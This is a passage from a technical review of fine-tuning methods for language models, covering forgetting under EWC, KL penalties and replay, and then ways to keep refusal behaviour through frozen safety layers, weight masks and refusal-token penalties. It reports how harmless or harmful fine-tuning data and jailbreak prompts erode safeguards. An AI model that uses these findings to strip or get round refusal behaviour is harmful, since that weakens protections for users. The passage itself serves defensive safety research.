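F reflects only the abilities that the model uses on the chosen text. If the law firm estimated F from encyclopedia articles, EWC might only weakly penalise weight changes that damage the model's programming ability. The original training data would be the natural choice, but a user who downloads a model rarely has access to them.

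### Many small changes can outweigh one large one

Ignoring interactions between weights could be a much bigger problem. Suppose 10,000 weights all push the same output in the same direction, so every entry of F, on and off the diagonal, is 1. The correct penalty is then half the square of the summed changes.

| Change | Distance moved | EWC's estimate of the cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight moves by 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
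| All 10,000 move by 0.001, with random signs | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.005 on average |
| All 10,000 move by 0.001, with the same sign | 0.1 | 0.005 | 50 |

In the last row, the weights move a tenth as far as in the first, but the loss rises 100 times as much. EWC underestimates this rise by a factor of 10,000 because its estimate is accurate only if the signs of the weight changes are unrelated.

Real updates can have this kind of structure. In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) measured how much the outputs of several open models changed per unit of weight change. This measure, leverage, is ½ΔᵀFΔ for a real update divided by the same quantity for a random update of the same size. A leverage of 1 means training changed the outputs only as much as a random update would have. Shiromani computed leverage with the full F, including all interactions between weights, then again with the signs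 of the update randomised, which leaves only the part that EWC can detect. The table covers Olmo-3-7B, Tülu-3-8B and Zephyr-7B.

| Training stage | Distance moved, relative to the size of the weights | Leverage | True cost divided by EWC's estimate (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long stretches of pretraining | 37–38% | 0.78–0.95 | 0.87 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15–16% | 5.4–5.7 | 3.2 |
| Reinforcement learning from the base model | 0.06–0.15% | 388–1,508 | 616 |
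| Preference training | about 0.01–0.1% | 378–22,570 | 1,702 |

The diagonal estimate is therefore about three times too low for supervised fine-tuning and hundreds or thousands of times too low for the other two kinds of post-training. Assuming that F stays constant as the weights move caused only a modest error by comparison. In six released updates that Shiromani checked, the actual KL divergence was at most 2.1 times what the full quadratic formula gave. However, none of these models was trained with EWC, which might produce updates with a different structure.

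Reinforcement learning had roughly 130 times the leverage of supervised fine-tuning, but supervised fine-tuning moved the weights at least 100 times as far, and the change in outputs grows with the square of the distance. If random updates of the same size change the outputs about equally at both starting points, supervised fine-tuning changed them far more overall. Judging an update therefore requires both its distance and its leverage.

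Shiromani also tested whether an update's effect depends on particular weights, by resetting randomly chosen weights to their original values and scaling up the remaining changes to compensate. In OLMo-2-1B after reinforcement learning, resetting 90% of the weights this way caused only 2% as much divergence as training had. If the update had worked mainly through one super weight, the test would have disrupted it, either by resetting that weight or by making its change ten times larger. The small divergence is therefore strong evidence that the update's effect was spread over many weights. The same procedure did not preserve the effect of supervised updates, perhaps because their changes are larger and less coordinated.

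Rounding can distort Fisher-based measurements too. When Shiromani trained Qwen2.5-0.5B in bf16 at low learning rates without a 32-bit master copy of the weights, weights with high Fisher information accounted for 5 to 14 times as much of the squared change as expected. The pattern disappeared when a 32-bit master copy was used. A researcher who saw only the bf16 result could wrongly conclude that fine-tuning disproportionately changes important weights.

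### Tests of importance-weighted penalties

Computing Fisher information for a whole language model is slow. Song, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Alleviate Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs Finetuning?*, replace it with a score that they collect during a short round of extra training on the Pile, a large collection of general text. At each step, they multiply a weight's gradient by its movement to estimate how much that movement reduced the loss. The score is

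importance(i) = total loss reduction from weight i / ((total change in weight i)² + a small constant)

They then fine-tune on the new task with a penalty on each weight proportional to its score, and scale the penalty up in layers with high scores. Computing the scores took about 1.2 hours per model, while computing the Fisher information for an earlier method, EWC-LoRA, took 26 to 27 hours.

The table gives their results for Llama 3.2-3B. Each cell shows perplexity on the Pile, their measure of retention, followed by accuracy on the new task.

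| Method | Science questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.94; 95.1% | 4.94; 18.5% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 5.05; 96.2% | 5.04; 53.7% |
| Extra training on the Pile, then LoRA without a penalty | 5.31; 96.1% | 5.15; 53.1% |
| EWC-LoRA | 4.88; 96.3% | 4.79; 56.4% |
| Song and colleagues' penalty | 4.64; 97.1% | 4.64; 55.8% |

Both penalties improved retention without reducing accuracy on the new tasks. The differences were smaller in GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion weights. Medical training raised its perplexity from 3.28 to 3.49 with ordinary LoRA, 3.38 with EWC-LoRA and 3.34 with the new penalty.

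Part of Llama's apparent retention is new learning. Its perplexity of 4.64 with the penalty is better than the original model's 4.94, so the penalty must have preserved some of what the model learned from the extra training on the Pile. The researchers did not test whether other abilities survived. The original model scored 18.5% on the medical test, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so some of the gain there may come from learning the answer format.

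The experiment doesn't establish that the choice of weights mattered. Perplexity after medical training rose from 4.64 to 4.74 when the researchers removed the layer scaling, and to 5.15 when they removed the penalty altogether. They did not try a uniform penalty, or one with the scores shuffled among the weights, which would be the equivalent of a random mask in a freezing experiment. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) reports that scaling the penalty by Fisher information worked significantly better than using no per-weight scaling, but the baseline it describes trained without any penalty, so this comparison doesn't establish that the per-weight scaling mattered either.

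The results also provide no evidence about whether protecting super weights helps. Song and colleagues report that their scores for GPT-J take 3.5 GB, exactly the space needed to store one 32-bit number for each weight in the query and value matrices of its 28 attention blocks. The adapters evidently covered only those matrices, so every down-projection kept its original weights with or without a penalty. Scoring only those matrices also explains most of the method's storage advantage over EWC-LoRA, which needed 22.65 GB because it stored a number for nearly every weight in the model. Fisher information for the same matrices would take no more space than the new scores.

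### Predicting forgetting from the change in output

If forgetting depends on how a model's outputs change, a direct measure of that change should predict forgetting better than any distance between weights. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal tested this in *RL's Razor* (2025) by comparing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. For each task, they trained dozens of models with different settings and measured accuracy on the new task and performance on unrelated tests, such as MMLU and HellaSwag for the language model.

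Reinforcement learning improved the new skill while leaving earlier abilities nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy only with substantial forgetting, and the gap was widest in mathematics. The reinforcement learning included no added penalty on output changes.

To compare possible explanations for forgetting, they used a three-layer image classifier small enough to train many times. They first trained it to recognise clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each quantity explained when fitted with a quadratic curve.

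| Predictor | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original to the fine-tuned model, on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL divergence in the opposite direction | 0.93 |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information from the old task | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm (its largest singular value) | 0.58 |
| Change in activations (L2 distance) | 0.55 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

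In the small classifier, the Fisher-weighted distance, which is close to what EWC penalises, predicted forgetting far less well than KL divergence, even though it used old-task data and KL divergence did not. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues give no figures for the other predictors there, so the gap may be narrower.

They also varied the KL divergence deliberately. Any even digit counts as a correct answer for an image of an even digit, so many sets of labels are equally accurate. Supervised fine-tuning on the labels that required the smallest KL divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is better evidence than the correlation, although it comes from the small classifier.

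Reinforcement learning stays close to the original model because it trains on answers that the model already gives. Suppose that a model gives answer A with a probability of 0.6, B with 0.1 and C with 0.3, and that A and B are both correct. Keeping only the correct samples leads to probabilities of 0.86 for A and 0.14 for B. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this is the fully correct distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the original, here 0.36. A supervised dataset that always gives B as the answer leads to a divergence of 2.30, with the same accuracy. (The proof uses the divergence from the new model to the old one, whereas the best predictor in their experiments ran the other way.)

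*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves a related result for a simple model with one old and one new cluster of outputs. Training that minimises the KL divergence from the model to a target distribution keeps the correct share of probability on the old cluster. But the target already includes the old cluster, so the result doesn't cover training with a reward that depends only on the new task.

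Other studies have found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, so a linear fit would explain only about 27% of the variation in forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset, but on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, a larger divergence often went with less forgetting of instruction-following. Each of its correlations used only six data points, so these results are weak evidence against the general pattern.

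*RL Forgets!* (2026) raises the more basic objection that forgetting comes from changes in behaviour on old tasks, and that divergence on the new task is a good proxy for those changes only if the tasks are similar enough. In its experiments, reinforcement learning on a series of tasks still caused catastrophic forgetting. Adding the usual KL penalty, which compares the models on new-task prompts, did not reduce the forgetting and made new tasks harder to learn. If new-task divergence is a convenient proxy for old-task divergence and not the cause of forgetting, that would explain the lower correlations elsewhere.

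### Output penalties, replay and data selection

A user can apply the KL penalty to text that represents the abilities to keep, rather than to prompts from the new task. The penalty then measures the change in output that EWC only estimates, and it stays accurate as the weights move. Its main drawback is that training must also compute the original model's predictions for that text. Replay is simpler because it mixes such text into the training data as ordinary examples.

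*Towards a Data-Parameter Correspondence for LLMs* (2026) argues that replay and EWC impose the same constraint, one through data and the other through weights, so a user with little old data can compensate by raising λ. This is plausible for small updates. It is less plausible for larger ones, because replay computes fresh gradients at the current weights, while EWC keeps using the F measured at the start.

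*The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) tests replay and a KL penalty, separately and together, in LoRA fine-tuning of models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. The replay is approximate because it uses a substitute for the original training data. Each method reduced forgetting substantially, and the combination worked best. With a light penalty, the combination reduced forgetting by a factor of more than seven on average, and the models learned the new task as well as with ordinary fine-tuning. With a penalty ten times stronger, they forgot almost nothing but learned slightly less.

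Data selection tries to avoid harmful updates by leaving out the examples that cause them. Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, first calculate the update that would help most with the new task while keeping ½ΔᵀFΔ on reference text within a budget. They then choose training examples whose combined gradient comes close to that update. Unlike EWC, the method takes interactions into account, by keeping the directions in which F is largest. If g is the gradient of the new-task loss, the ideal update is proportional to

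−(F + αI)⁻¹g

where a smaller α corresponds to a tighter budget. For example, suppose that movement in one direction costs 25 times as much as in another and that the new task would benefit equally from both. With costs of 25 and 1 and α = 1, the update moves 13 times as far in the cheaper direction.

In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-weight OLMo-2 model on medical exam questions and used tests of social bias and truthfulness as the reference. They compared SAFE-DRIFT with three other selection methods, adding a KL penalty to two of them. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points, with standard deviations over three seeds.

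| Method | Medical questions | Reference tests | KL divergence on reference text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIR, no penalty | +3.6 ± 2.0 | −8.1 ± 3.6 | 4.21 |
| SAFE-DRIFT, no penalty | +3.4 ± 1.4 | −3.5 ± 3.2 | 4.00 |
| LESS with KL penalty | +2.1 ± 0.6 | +0.7 ± 1.3 | 1.97 |
| Prismatic with KL penalty | +3.0 ± 1.6 | +0.9 ± 2.1 | 1.53 |

The models with a KL penalty kept their reference scores and had less than half the divergence, while the differences in medical accuracy were within the noise. This favours the penalty over data selection alone, although the two can be combined. In another experiment, on emotional-support conversations, fine-tuning improved the reference scores even without a penalty, and the best penalty strength on validation data was zero.

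Jung and colleagues also report that SAFE-DRIFT beat replay when they trained a model on programming. It raised the share of problems solved by 13.2 points, compared with at most 5.2 points for the other selection methods with replay, and had the lowest divergence. But replay seems to have made those methods worse. LESS, for instance, gained 11.6 points without replay but only 2.2 with 10% replay, and its divergence rose from 0.0098 to 0.0152. This is likely because the replayed text paired equal numbers of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, which differ from what the model would write. Training on them therefore shifts its predictions, so this is a poor test of replay with ordinary text.

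They did not test EWC or any other weight penalty, but their results show that estimates of output change based on weights can be unreliable, even when they include interactions between weights. Across five models trained on programming, SAFE-DRIFT always had the smallest estimated change in output, but it had the lowest measured divergence in only two, including one tie. In OLMo-2-7B, its estimated change was about a twelfth of that for randomly selected data, but its measured divergence was slightly higher (0.0127 against 0.0106). The estimate matched the measured divergence more closely when they varied the settings in the medical experiment, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Still, a user can measure the divergence directly by running the original and fine-tuned models on the same reference text, which takes far less computation than fine-tuning.

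## Freezing weights to preserve safety behaviour

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a chat model much more likely to answer harmful requests. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 harmless examples of financial and general conversation. Its compliance rate, the share of harmful requests it answered instead of refusing, rose from 5.8% to 44.4%.

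A model can lose knowledge without losing refusal, or the reverse, so a mask that keeps general test scores high may not preserve refusal. Researchers have therefore tried to find and freeze the weights that refusal depends on. Freezing certain middle layers has worked much better than freezing scattered weights, which has mostly failed.

### Locating safety-related weights

*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) scores individual weights on a set of harmful requests paired with refusals. One score multiplies each weight by its gradient to estimate how much the loss on the refusals would change if the weight were set to zero. Many high-scoring weights matter for writing any text, so the paper compares this ranking with a second one based on ordinary instructions. In the Llama 2 chat models, about 3% of weights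 matter mainly for refusal. The paper calls these weights "safety-critical neurons", although each is a single entry in a matrix.

Li and colleagues look for safety-related layers instead. They run harmless and harmful requests through a model and measure the angle between pairs of requests' hidden states at the last token. In the first few layers, the angle between a harmless and a harmful request is no larger than the angle between two harmless ones. A gap between the two angles opens in the middle layers, then levels off. The corresponding base models, which have had no safety training, show no gap in any layer.

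To set the boundaries more exactly, they amplified the weights in a range of layers and counted how many harmless but alarming-sounding questions the model refused. Amplifying layers 6 to 14 of Llama-2-7B-chat by 15% raised refusals from 169 to 297 out of 721, more than any other range they tried. They call the layers with the largest effect safety layers.

A safety subspace is a set of directions, each a pattern across a whole matrix. Researchers usually derive it by subtracting the base model's weights from those of the safety-trained model and keeping the strongest singular components of the difference.

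None of these is a super weight. Three per cent of Llama2-7B is about 200 million weights, but the model has only one published super weight. It is in layer 1, well before the safety layers. Phi-3-mini's super weights are in layers 2 and 4, and its safety layers are 11 to 15. Freezing only the safety layers would leave the super weights of both models trainable.

### Freezing individual weights

Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B-chat on 10, 50 or 100 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. In each run they froze a different share of the weights, starting with those that ranked highest for safety. The table gives compliance rates on 100 harmful requests.

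| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.61% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19.22% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 28.83% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.05% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.27% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

The researchers conclude that freezing counteracts the damage only when the model is fine-tuned on 10 examples and more than half of its weights are frozen. Even then, the model answered almost a quarter of the harmful requests.

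The smallest mask is the most telling. The weights that matter mainly for refusal came from roughly the top 5% of the safety ranking, so a mask of about 10% should already have covered most of them. Yet it made no measurable difference. (With 100 requests, the standard error of a rate near 50% is about five percentage points.)

Wei and colleagues, following Lee and others (2024), suggest that fine-tuning creates pathways around the original safety mechanism. On this view, the frozen weights still work as before, but the rest of the model learns to produce an answer without them.

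Another possibility is that training changes the inputs to the frozen weights, as Aguilar found for general capabilities. In that case, the frozen weights' output on a harmful request should also change, whereas it should stay much the same if the model bypasses the old mechanism.

The experiment did not test freezing a random set of weights of the same size. The improvement from 53% to 23% could therefore come from training only a third of the model, regardless of which weights were frozen.

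### Freezing whole layers

Li and colleagues froze the safety layers of four models and trained everything else. As controls, they instead froze the layers before the safety layers, the layers after them, or an equal share of individual weights chosen by Wei and colleagues' method. The table shows the percentage of 520 harmful requests that each model complied with after training on the 1,000 harmless examples. Layers are numbered from zero.

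| Model and safety layers | Before training | Full fine-tuning | Safety layers frozen | Earlier layers frozen | Later layers frozen | Individual weights frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 6–12 | 5.8% | 44.4% | 9.6% | 59.4% | 37.3% | 43.7% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, 6–14 | 1.4% | 10.6% | 2.9% | 33.7% | 13.7% | 12.7% |
| Gemma-2B-it, 6–11 | 3.3% | 18.3% | 5.6% | 19.4% | 19.8% | 17.7% |
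| Phi-3-mini, 11–15 | 0.8% | 40.0% | 7.1% | 34.0% | 35.1% | 38.5% |

Freezing the safety layers prevented most of the damage in every model, and the models still learned. Rouge-L, which measures how closely a model's wording matches reference answers, averaged 0.274 whether the safety layers were frozen or all layers were fine-tuned. Average MMLU accuracy was 54.7% with the safety layers frozen and 54.2% with full fine-tuning.

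Freezing the safety layers gave even more protection when the fine-tuning data was harmless but written in an especially compliant style. Full fine-tuning on this data raised the average compliance rate from 2.8% to 60.8%, but the rate reached 5.6% when the safety layers were frozen.

Harmful examples were harder to defend against. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two of the models on 1,000 harmless examples plus 50, 100 or 200 harmful ones.

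| Harmful examples added | Llama-2, full fine-tuning | Llama-2, safety layers frozen | Phi-3, full fine-tuning | Phi-3, safety layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26.0% | 7.9% | 59.4% | 8.1% |
| 100 | 53.7% | 25.6% | 90.7% | 23.3% |
| 200 | 93.5% | 68.3% | 98.8% | 78.8% |

Freezing helped in all six comparisons, but after fine-tuning on 200 harmful examples, both models still answered more than two-thirds of the harmful requests. The method is therefore better suited to a user who wants to avoid accidental damage than to a company that lets strangers fine-tune its model.

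### Why the freezing results disagree

The size of the frozen part does not explain why freezing the safety layers works better. Wei and colleagues froze up to two-thirds of Llama-2 without much success, while its nine safety layers are just over a quarter of its 32 layers. The cleanest comparison is in Gemma-2B, where the experiment divides the 18 layers into three blocks of six. Freezing the middle block gave a compliance rate of 5.6%, against 19.4% for the first block and 19.8% for the last.

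Differences in training data explain part of the disagreement. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised Llama-2's compliance to 94%, while in Li and colleagues', 1,000 harmless examples raised it to only 10.6%. The first set-up weakened refusal far more, and a partial defence looks better when fine-tuning weakens refusal less. Wei and colleagues' masks also helped most in their mildest setting. But freezing individual weights still failed in Li and colleagues' experiment, where conditions were milder.

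Li and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0003 for Llama-2 on harmless data, which is high for full fine-tuning, and 0.00001 on contaminated data. Freezing the safety layers helped at both rates, so the benefit did not depend on the high rate. However, they compared freezing with full fine-tuning at the same rate, so it is unclear whether lowering the rate alone would also have preserved refusal.

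Reduced learning seems to account for some of the benefit, but not most of it. On the data in the compliant style, freezing the layers after the safety layers lowered average compliance from 60.8% to 46.8%, about a quarter of the improvement from freezing the safety layers. Freezing the layers before the safety layers raised it to 65.0%. On ordinary harmless data, freezing those earlier layers more than tripled Llama-2's compliance rate compared with full fine-tuning. Freezing early layers may therefore weaken safety, even though Zheng and colleagues found that freezing the bottom layers helped a model keep its factual skills.

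A difference in scoring may also matter. Wei and colleagues score weights by the estimated effect of zeroing them. Aguilar found that score to be a poor guide to which weights to freeze to preserve general capabilities, and the same could be true for refusal.

*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this idea. The researchers ranked weights by the size of their gradients on refusals, which measures sensitivity to small changes, and froze the top 10% in each matrix they selected. After training on school mathematics problems, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an average compliance rate of 9.2% with these weights frozen, compared with 20.8% after full fine-tuning. Its mathematics accuracy was 40.4% with freezing and 41.2% without.

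This mask was about the same size as the one that had no effect in Wei and colleagues' experiments. The training data and tests differed too, so the scoring rule may not explain the different results. To find out, researchers would have to compare masks based on each ranking, and a random mask of the same size, in a single set-up.

### Safety and usefulness share directions

A mask could protect refusal without hindering useful learning if safety and useful learning occupied separate parts of the weight space. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in five models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and Qwen2.5 1.5B, 3B and 7B.

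They built candidate safety subspaces from two kinds of weight change. One was the difference between a base model and its released safety-trained version. The other was the change that occurred when they trained the base model themselves on safe answers alone. If the columns of U are the k strongest output directions of such a change, any later update Δ splits into two parts:

Δ = UUᵀΔ + (I − UUᵀ)Δ

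The first part lies inside the subspace and the second outside it. The researchers applied one part at a time and measured the model's behaviour.

One experiment compared models fine-tuned on mathematics with models fine-tuned on harmful answers. The share of the update that fell inside the subspace was about the same for both. Keeping only that part made the mathematics update more useful than keeping an equally large random part, but also made the harmful update more harmful. The subspace therefore seems to contain directions in which any update has a large effect, rather than directions specific to safety.

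They then trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful data and tried to filter out the harm. In Qwen2.5-3B, the full update raised mathematics accuracy from 61% to 73% and the average harm score from 1.47 to 1.99 on a scale of 1 to 5. With half of the directions removed, the model scored 65% and 1.69, so it kept a third of the improvement in mathematics and about 40% of the increase in harm. Using a random subspace instead gave 64% and 1.57. (The paper's text and table caption disagree about which half of the directions the researchers removed, but usefulness and harm fall together on either reading.)

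Direct comparisons of the updates gave a similar result. For the released safety-trained models, the useful and harmful updates overlapped more with each other than either did with the original safety training. Activations on thousands of prompts also showed no separate region for harmful ones. In some models, harmful prompts from one collection had more in common with mathematics questions than with harmful prompts from another collection.

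These results make it unlikely that any mask based on the strongest directions of safety training can remove harm without also removing useful learning. The experiments tested linear subspaces, so they don't rule out masks based on individual weights or on a boundary between layers, which might divide the model differently.

Freezing weights from the start of training also differs from removing part of a finished update. Ponkshe and colleagues found no single layer in which projection separated safety from usefulness, yet Li and colleagues could freeze whole layers without a clear loss in task performance. When those layers are frozen throughout training, the other layers can learn the task in a different way, which they can't do if a projection is applied afterwards.

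### Changing the coordinates before freezing

Kim and colleagues argue that masks of individual weights fail because refusal depends on combinations of weights. Their method, WSR-Tune, therefore freezes combinations. For each selected matrix W, it works as follows:

1. Run harmful requests paired with refusals through the model, and collect the matrix's inputs as the columns of H.
2. Find the main directions of those inputs from HHᵀ = UΣUᵀ.
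3. Rewrite the matrix as W̃ = WU, so that each entry describes how one output responds to one input direction.
4. Rank the entries of W̃ by the size of their gradients on the refusals, and freeze the top 10%.
5. Fine-tune the remaining entries on the new task.

For example, if a row has weights (2, 1) and the input direction is (0.6, 0.8), the entry to freeze is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Training could still change the weights to (2.8, 0.4), because 2.8 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 is also 2. The row would respond to that input direction exactly as before.

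This could incidentally limit changes to a super weight. If the sample includes the token where the super weight receives its extreme input, that input dominates HHᵀ, so one of the directions should nearly align with that input channel. If the method froze the matching entry in the super weight's row, the super weight could hardly change.

For each method, the table gives the compliance rate, then accuracy on the new task. The compliance rate is an average over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak prompt, which disguise or reword a request to get past a model's refusals. The new task was school mathematics for the Llama 2, Qwen and Gemma models and competition mathematics for the other two. The second method adds safety examples, equal to 10% of the training set, to the new data. The third freezes safety neurons that make up at most 1% of the model.

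| Model | Full fine-tuning | Safety examples added | Safety neurons frozen | WSR-Tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 20.8%; 41.2% | 13.6%; 38.4% | 27.2%; 39.0% | 6.9%; 39.0% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 10.0%; 45.9% | 5.8%; 46.6% | 29.0%; 48.2% | 1.4%; 49.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 8.7%; 21.5% | 8.2%; 22.3% | 21.8%; 19.4% | 6.4%; 22.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 9.3%; 12.1% | 6.2%; 14.0% | 54.4%; 13.6% | 5.6%; 13.7% |
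| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.6%; 67.3% | 6.7%; 67.7% | 37.6%; 69.5% | 2.7%; 70.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 5.4%; 69.8% | 8.5%; 70.9% | 36.9%; 74.4% | 5.0%; 70.8% |

WSR-Tune had the lowest compliance rate of the four methods in every model, and its task accuracy was usually at least as high as that of full fine-tuning. However, the margins were small in several cases, and in Llama-3.1-8B, simply adding safety examples did almost as well.

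Freezing safety neurons gave worse results than full fine-tuning in all six models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the compliance rate was almost six times as high with freezing as with full fine-tuning. Some other difference between the runs is a more likely cause than the freezing itself, because training 99% of a model should produce nearly the same model as training all of it.

The new coordinates also contribute less than they appear to in the table. The ordinary gradient-based mask had already cut Llama-2-7B-Chat's compliance rate from 20.8% to 9.2%, so the change of coordinates accounted for only 2.3 points of the 13.9-point improvement. It also came with a 1.4-point drop in mathematics accuracy. Both differences are small for a comparison that used one random seed.

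Freezing 1% of the entries in the new coordinates gave a compliance rate of 6.8%, and freezing 10% made little difference, giving 6.9%. Freezing the most important 1% may be enough. But the change of coordinates may also contribute, because Adam scales each coordinate separately and so makes different updates in the new coordinates even if nothing is frozen. A run in the new coordinates with nothing frozen would show how much of the benefit comes from the change of coordinates alone.

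Kim and colleagues' measurements suggest that the separation is partial. On examples not used to build the mask, the frozen directions carried 53% of the squared size of the activations for safety data and 36% for mathematics, compared with 32% and 29% for the ordinary mask. The new coordinates make the mask more selective, but it still covers much of what the model uses for mathematics, as expected from Ponkshe and colleagues' results.

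### Penalising updates and refusal words

Penalising changes along sensitive directions is a softer alternative to freezing weights. *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization* (Das, Borah and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method of this kind, called AlignGuard-LoRA. The method splits each LoRA update into a part along the directions with the highest Fisher information and a remainder. It penalises the first part according to its Fisher information, applies a separate penalty to the remainder, and discourages overlap between the two.

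The researchers report up to 50% less loss of safety behaviour than with standard fine-tuning, and task scores within a few points of full fine-tuning. They tested only one version of Llama 3.

A more basic problem is that Das and colleagues define the Fisher information using the loss on the new task. Elastic weight consolidation uses data that represent the abilities to keep, but this version finds the directions that matter most for the new task and treats them as critical to safety. They report that movement along these directions reduces refusal, but any large change in behaviour may do the same, which would fit Ponkshe and colleagues' findings. Applying an equally strong penalty to randomly chosen directions would help to show whether these directions matter more for refusal than others. The published comparison of the method's components reports task scores, so it doesn't show which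 component protects refusal.

Other methods constrain the words of the answer. Qi and others (2024) argue that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response. A model that starts with a refusal will usually continue with one. They propose a penalty that keeps the fine-tuned model closest to the original on those first tokens. The penalty depends on a token's position, not on which word it is.

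*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces PACT, a method that constrains specific tokens instead. PACT compares a safety-trained model with its base model on responses to harmful requests to find the tokens whose probability safety training raises most. For Qwen2.5-7B, the top ten include "I", "cannot" and "assistant". During fine-tuning, PACT penalises changes in these tokens' probabilities relative to the original model and leaves other tokens largely unconstrained.

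To check the choice of tokens, the researchers raised the scores of 50 safety tokens while Qwen2.5-7B was answering harmful requests. The compliance rate fell from 33.5% to 0.5%. Raising the scores of 50 random tokens gave a rate of 35.0%, so the effect was specific to the safety tokens. This is to be expected, since a model pushed towards "I" and "cannot" will tend to refuse any request. The test doesn't show whether the model could still answer harmless requests.

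With up to 10% harmful data in the training set, PACT kept compliance with harmful requests between 5.8% and 9.3% on the StrongReject test and between 13.5% and 29.5% on the HarmBench test. These results cover four models and three tasks, and Wang and colleagues describe task accuracy as comparable to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

As described, the penalty compares probabilities only within the set of safety tokens, and the code needs checking to see whether it rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose the original model gives "I" a probability of 0.6 and "cannot" 0.2, and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.06 and 0.02. If the code rescales each pair, both pairs become 0.75 and 0.25. With equal safety weights, the penalty would then be zero even though both words had become ten times less likely.

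An output penalty has one clear advantage over a mask, which is that it still applies if training changes the model's behaviour through weights that aren't frozen. But the penalty measures changes only on the training text. If that text contains nothing like a harmful request, the penalty may not detect a change that affects only the model's responses to such requests.

### How to judge a claim of preserved safety

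A convincing test of a protection method needs all of the following.

1. Use several refusal tests, including jailbreak prompts. With safety neurons frozen, Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused every direct request in Kim and colleagues' tests, but it answered 45.6% of the prompts from PAIR, a program that rewrites requests automatically. The answers also need a judge that reads them in full, because a search for refusal phrases counts gibberish as compliance.
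2. Measure over-refusal with harmless questions that sound dangerous, both before and after training. Ordinary trivia is too easy. The benchmark that Das and colleagues built takes its safe prompts from MMLU, and a model could answer all of those while refusing to explain how to kill a computer process.
3. Report task performance next to every safety score. A method called AsFT, which Kim and colleagues also tested, cut the compliance rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat to 5.3%, lower than WSR-Tune's. But mathematics accuracy was only 19.7%, less than half the score after full fine-tuning.
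4. Include the same controls as for general capabilities, a random mask and full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate. If the method freezes whole layers, the control should be an equally large block of other layers.
5. Train on both harmless and contaminated data. A defence that works on the first may give way on the second, as the safety layers did with 200 harmful examples.
6. Repeat each run with several seeds.

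If the claim is that freezing a super weight preserves refusal, the control run freezes another large weight in the same row, as it does for general capabilities. If refusal survives equally well in both runs, freezing the super weight was not what protected it.
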